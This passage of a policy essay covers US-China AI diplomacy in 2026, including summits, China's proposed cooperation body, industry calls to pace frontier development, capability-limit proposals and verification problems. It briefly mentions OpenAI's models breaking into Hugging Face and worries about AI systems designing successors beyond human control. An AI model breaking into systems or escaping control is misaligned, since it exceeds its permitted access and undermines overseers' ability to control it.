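Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Pacific Rim economies in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The safety institutes have had difficulty comparing scores, so shared testing methods would be a real step towards verification. But Bessent was expressing a hope, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails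 because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control".

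A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this claim. Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

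The broad commitment would rule out a drone that chooses its own targets, while the narrow one would allow thousands of such drones if a person had ordered the attack. "Involved" is weaker than the 2024 wording, which kept people in control of the decision. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

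| Date | Subject | Where the agreement appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | A White House statement |
| September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Separate written statements from both governments |
| September 2026 | Calling AI "super intelligence" | The White House's account only |
| November 2026 | Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, as something he expected |
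| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview only |

Competition over chips continued throughout. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute remained unresolved after the meeting. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami.

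### China's proposed organisation

At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and officials suggested basing it there. It would help countries to share technology, narrow the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. China said it would respect differences between national policies and particularly wanted to help developing countries.

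Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, presented the idea to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany. Xi promoted the organisation again that November at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in South Korea, when it was still a proposal and had no founding members.

The organisation would mainly serve one of the functions described in the 2023 proposals, helping governments to agree. China did not propose that the organisation inspect data centres or limit training. Countries that want cheap models and help using them have good reason to be interested, and China would gain new customers for its companies and influence over standards. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, has little reason to join a body based in Shanghai. Even if most governments join, the organisation will not settle the contest between the United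 States and China, the two states whose developers matter most.

### The companies ask again

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies renewed their calls for international action in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 have signed, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Nolan reports that they include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

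The signatories worry about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, though the signatories did not ask for a pause. No company can credibly slow down alone, since it would lose ground to less cautious rivals and could not prove to them that it had slowed.

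"Pacing" is a vague term, so IFP proposed a definition. Governments would identify the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute to making the research safer or helping more people use existing AI. Under this definition, progress might still be much faster than it was in 2026. IFP also recommended that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification.

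This is a sensible way to start, because two governments can discuss a threshold before they agree on whether AI will reach it. IFP was unsure how much automation would speed up progress, and noted that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. In November, METR calculated from OpenAI's data that one measure of OpenAI's base models had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. That makes early preparation more urgent, though it does not show how dangerous the result will be.

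In 2023 Amodei co-signed the IPAIS proposal for a panel with no power over companies. But in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that transparency is no longer enough. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

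These would be national rules. But Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may soon be less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, which would call for stricter measures. In September he proposed a three-step plan to curb AI development, arguing that "we owe it to humanity to try" (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*).

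On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI returned to the idea of limiting AI capability, for which their 2023 post had offered no measure. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), this time they offered a measure that Pachocki had suggested, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

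Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on the same measure and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Under an international limit, an inspector could calculate perplexity quickly if given the right model, but a cheat could also hand over a weaker model and keep its best one in the laboratory.

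Treaties are seventh among Mustafa Suleyman's ten steps for containing AI, after technical research and audits. The calls made in 2026 follow roughly the same order, with thresholds, measurements and tools first and a binding agreement later. They are more practical than the 2023 proposals in this respect. The AI companies have also become much richer since 2023, and their leaders are still building the systems whose development they want governments to help them slow.

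### The White House accord

The main commitment the US government has obtained from its companies is voluntary and national. On 29 September 2026, four days after Xi's visit ended, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

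An outside auditor could give the US government information that the Seoul commitments did not guarantee. But participation is voluntary, the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the accord does not limit what they may develop. Chinese developers have made no matching promise, and China has no right to see the audit results. The accord therefore does not change the game between the two countries, because it gives neither side a reason to believe that the other is holding back.

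If American auditors knew how to establish what a company had trained, and companies were used to keeping the records, the United States could more easily prove to China that it was complying with a future agreement. China would need equivalent arrangements that Americans could trust.

### Cheating, incumbents and the American lead

The risk of cheating is greater for automated research than for large training runs. Governments may be able to notice the largest training runs, but AI agents doing research look much like those writing ordinary software, since both are finished models running in a data centre. Inspectors would have to find out what the agents were working on. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and test sites for monitoring hardware, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without permission. Until some of this works, the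 chance of catching cheating in time may well be too low to support an agreement on pacing.

A second objection is that limits would protect the companies already at the frontier. If everyone must slow down at the same level, the leaders keep their customers and their rivals lose the chance to overtake them. Under IFP's definition, a leading company that slowed its research might move the compute to serving customers, which would probably be profitable. Defenders can reply that high enough thresholds would restrain only the leaders and let smaller firms catch up. IFP warns that unrestricted automation could also concentrate power, by widening the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. Both dangers are real, and a government could reduce the first by not letting companies help set the thresholds.

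American critics worry most about losing the lead to China. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Chinese models with public weights trail closed models by only a few months on hacking tasks, so if American companies alone paused for a year, they would probably lose their lead in hacking. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against a verified agreement under which both countries slow down, because the gap would not have to close.

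But a country that expects to win may not want such an agreement. Suppose that in the game the United States values an open race at 3.5 because it is confident of staying ahead. It would then prefer the race to mutual limits, which are worth 3, however good the inspectors were. China worries that an agreement would keep it in second place permanently. To get both countries to sign, negotiators might have to offer China something else, such as access to chips or a limit that let it catch up to the agreed level.

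IFP proposes first extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. Seven of its 23 recommendations are meant to do this, including stricter chip controls and better protection of model weights, while two concern international cooperation. A larger lead would give the United States more room to slow down safely. But it would also give China more reason to believe that American talk of safety is meant to hold China back, and it might tempt Washington to keep racing. The policy makes sense as preparation for a bargain only if American officials decide in advance what they would accept in return.

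### Whether a crisis must come first

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can overcome these obstacles. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only when inaction harms governments and companies too much to ignore, for example after AI causes a financial collapse or people lose control of a system. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens vetoes. In the game, it would change what leaders think a race is worth.

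Their examples include Chernobyl, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to new bank rules and the Financial Stability Board. They do not want a crisis, and they warn that one can also leave governments divided, as the disjointed response to COVID-19 showed. They found that governments respond best when institutions, expertise and monitoring are already in place, so they advise governments to draft treaties and agree on red lines beforehand, give safety institutes formal duties in an emergency, and set up back-channels like the Cold War hotlines.

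The events since March give this argument mixed support. Trump and Xi agreed to start their dialogue in May, two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so governments evidently do not need a disaster to begin talking. The break-in alarmed researchers and helped prompt the employees' statement, but it did not lead to binding limits, perhaps because it was too small. A much larger incident could also push the two countries apart, especially if each blamed the other's models or one government concluded it needed better AI for its own defence.

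In December 2026 Chatham House argued for using Britain's presidency of the G20, an approach that depends on ordinary diplomacy working. The group includes the United States, China and most other large economies, and its president sets the agenda for a year of meetings. But the G20 works by consensus and its communiqués are not treaties. If Britain asked for limits on frontier AI in 2027, the United States could weaken the text or refuse it, as it did in Paris.

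The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board in London in April 2009, about six months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They could act that quickly partly because they enlarged an existing forum of financial officials, which had met since 1999. A British presidency could aim for a similarly modest step on AI, such as agreeing on a common definition of a serious incident and a list of the officials each country would call. The United States and China need both the definition and the list for their own channel to work, and neither country would have to accept a limit on its models to provide them.
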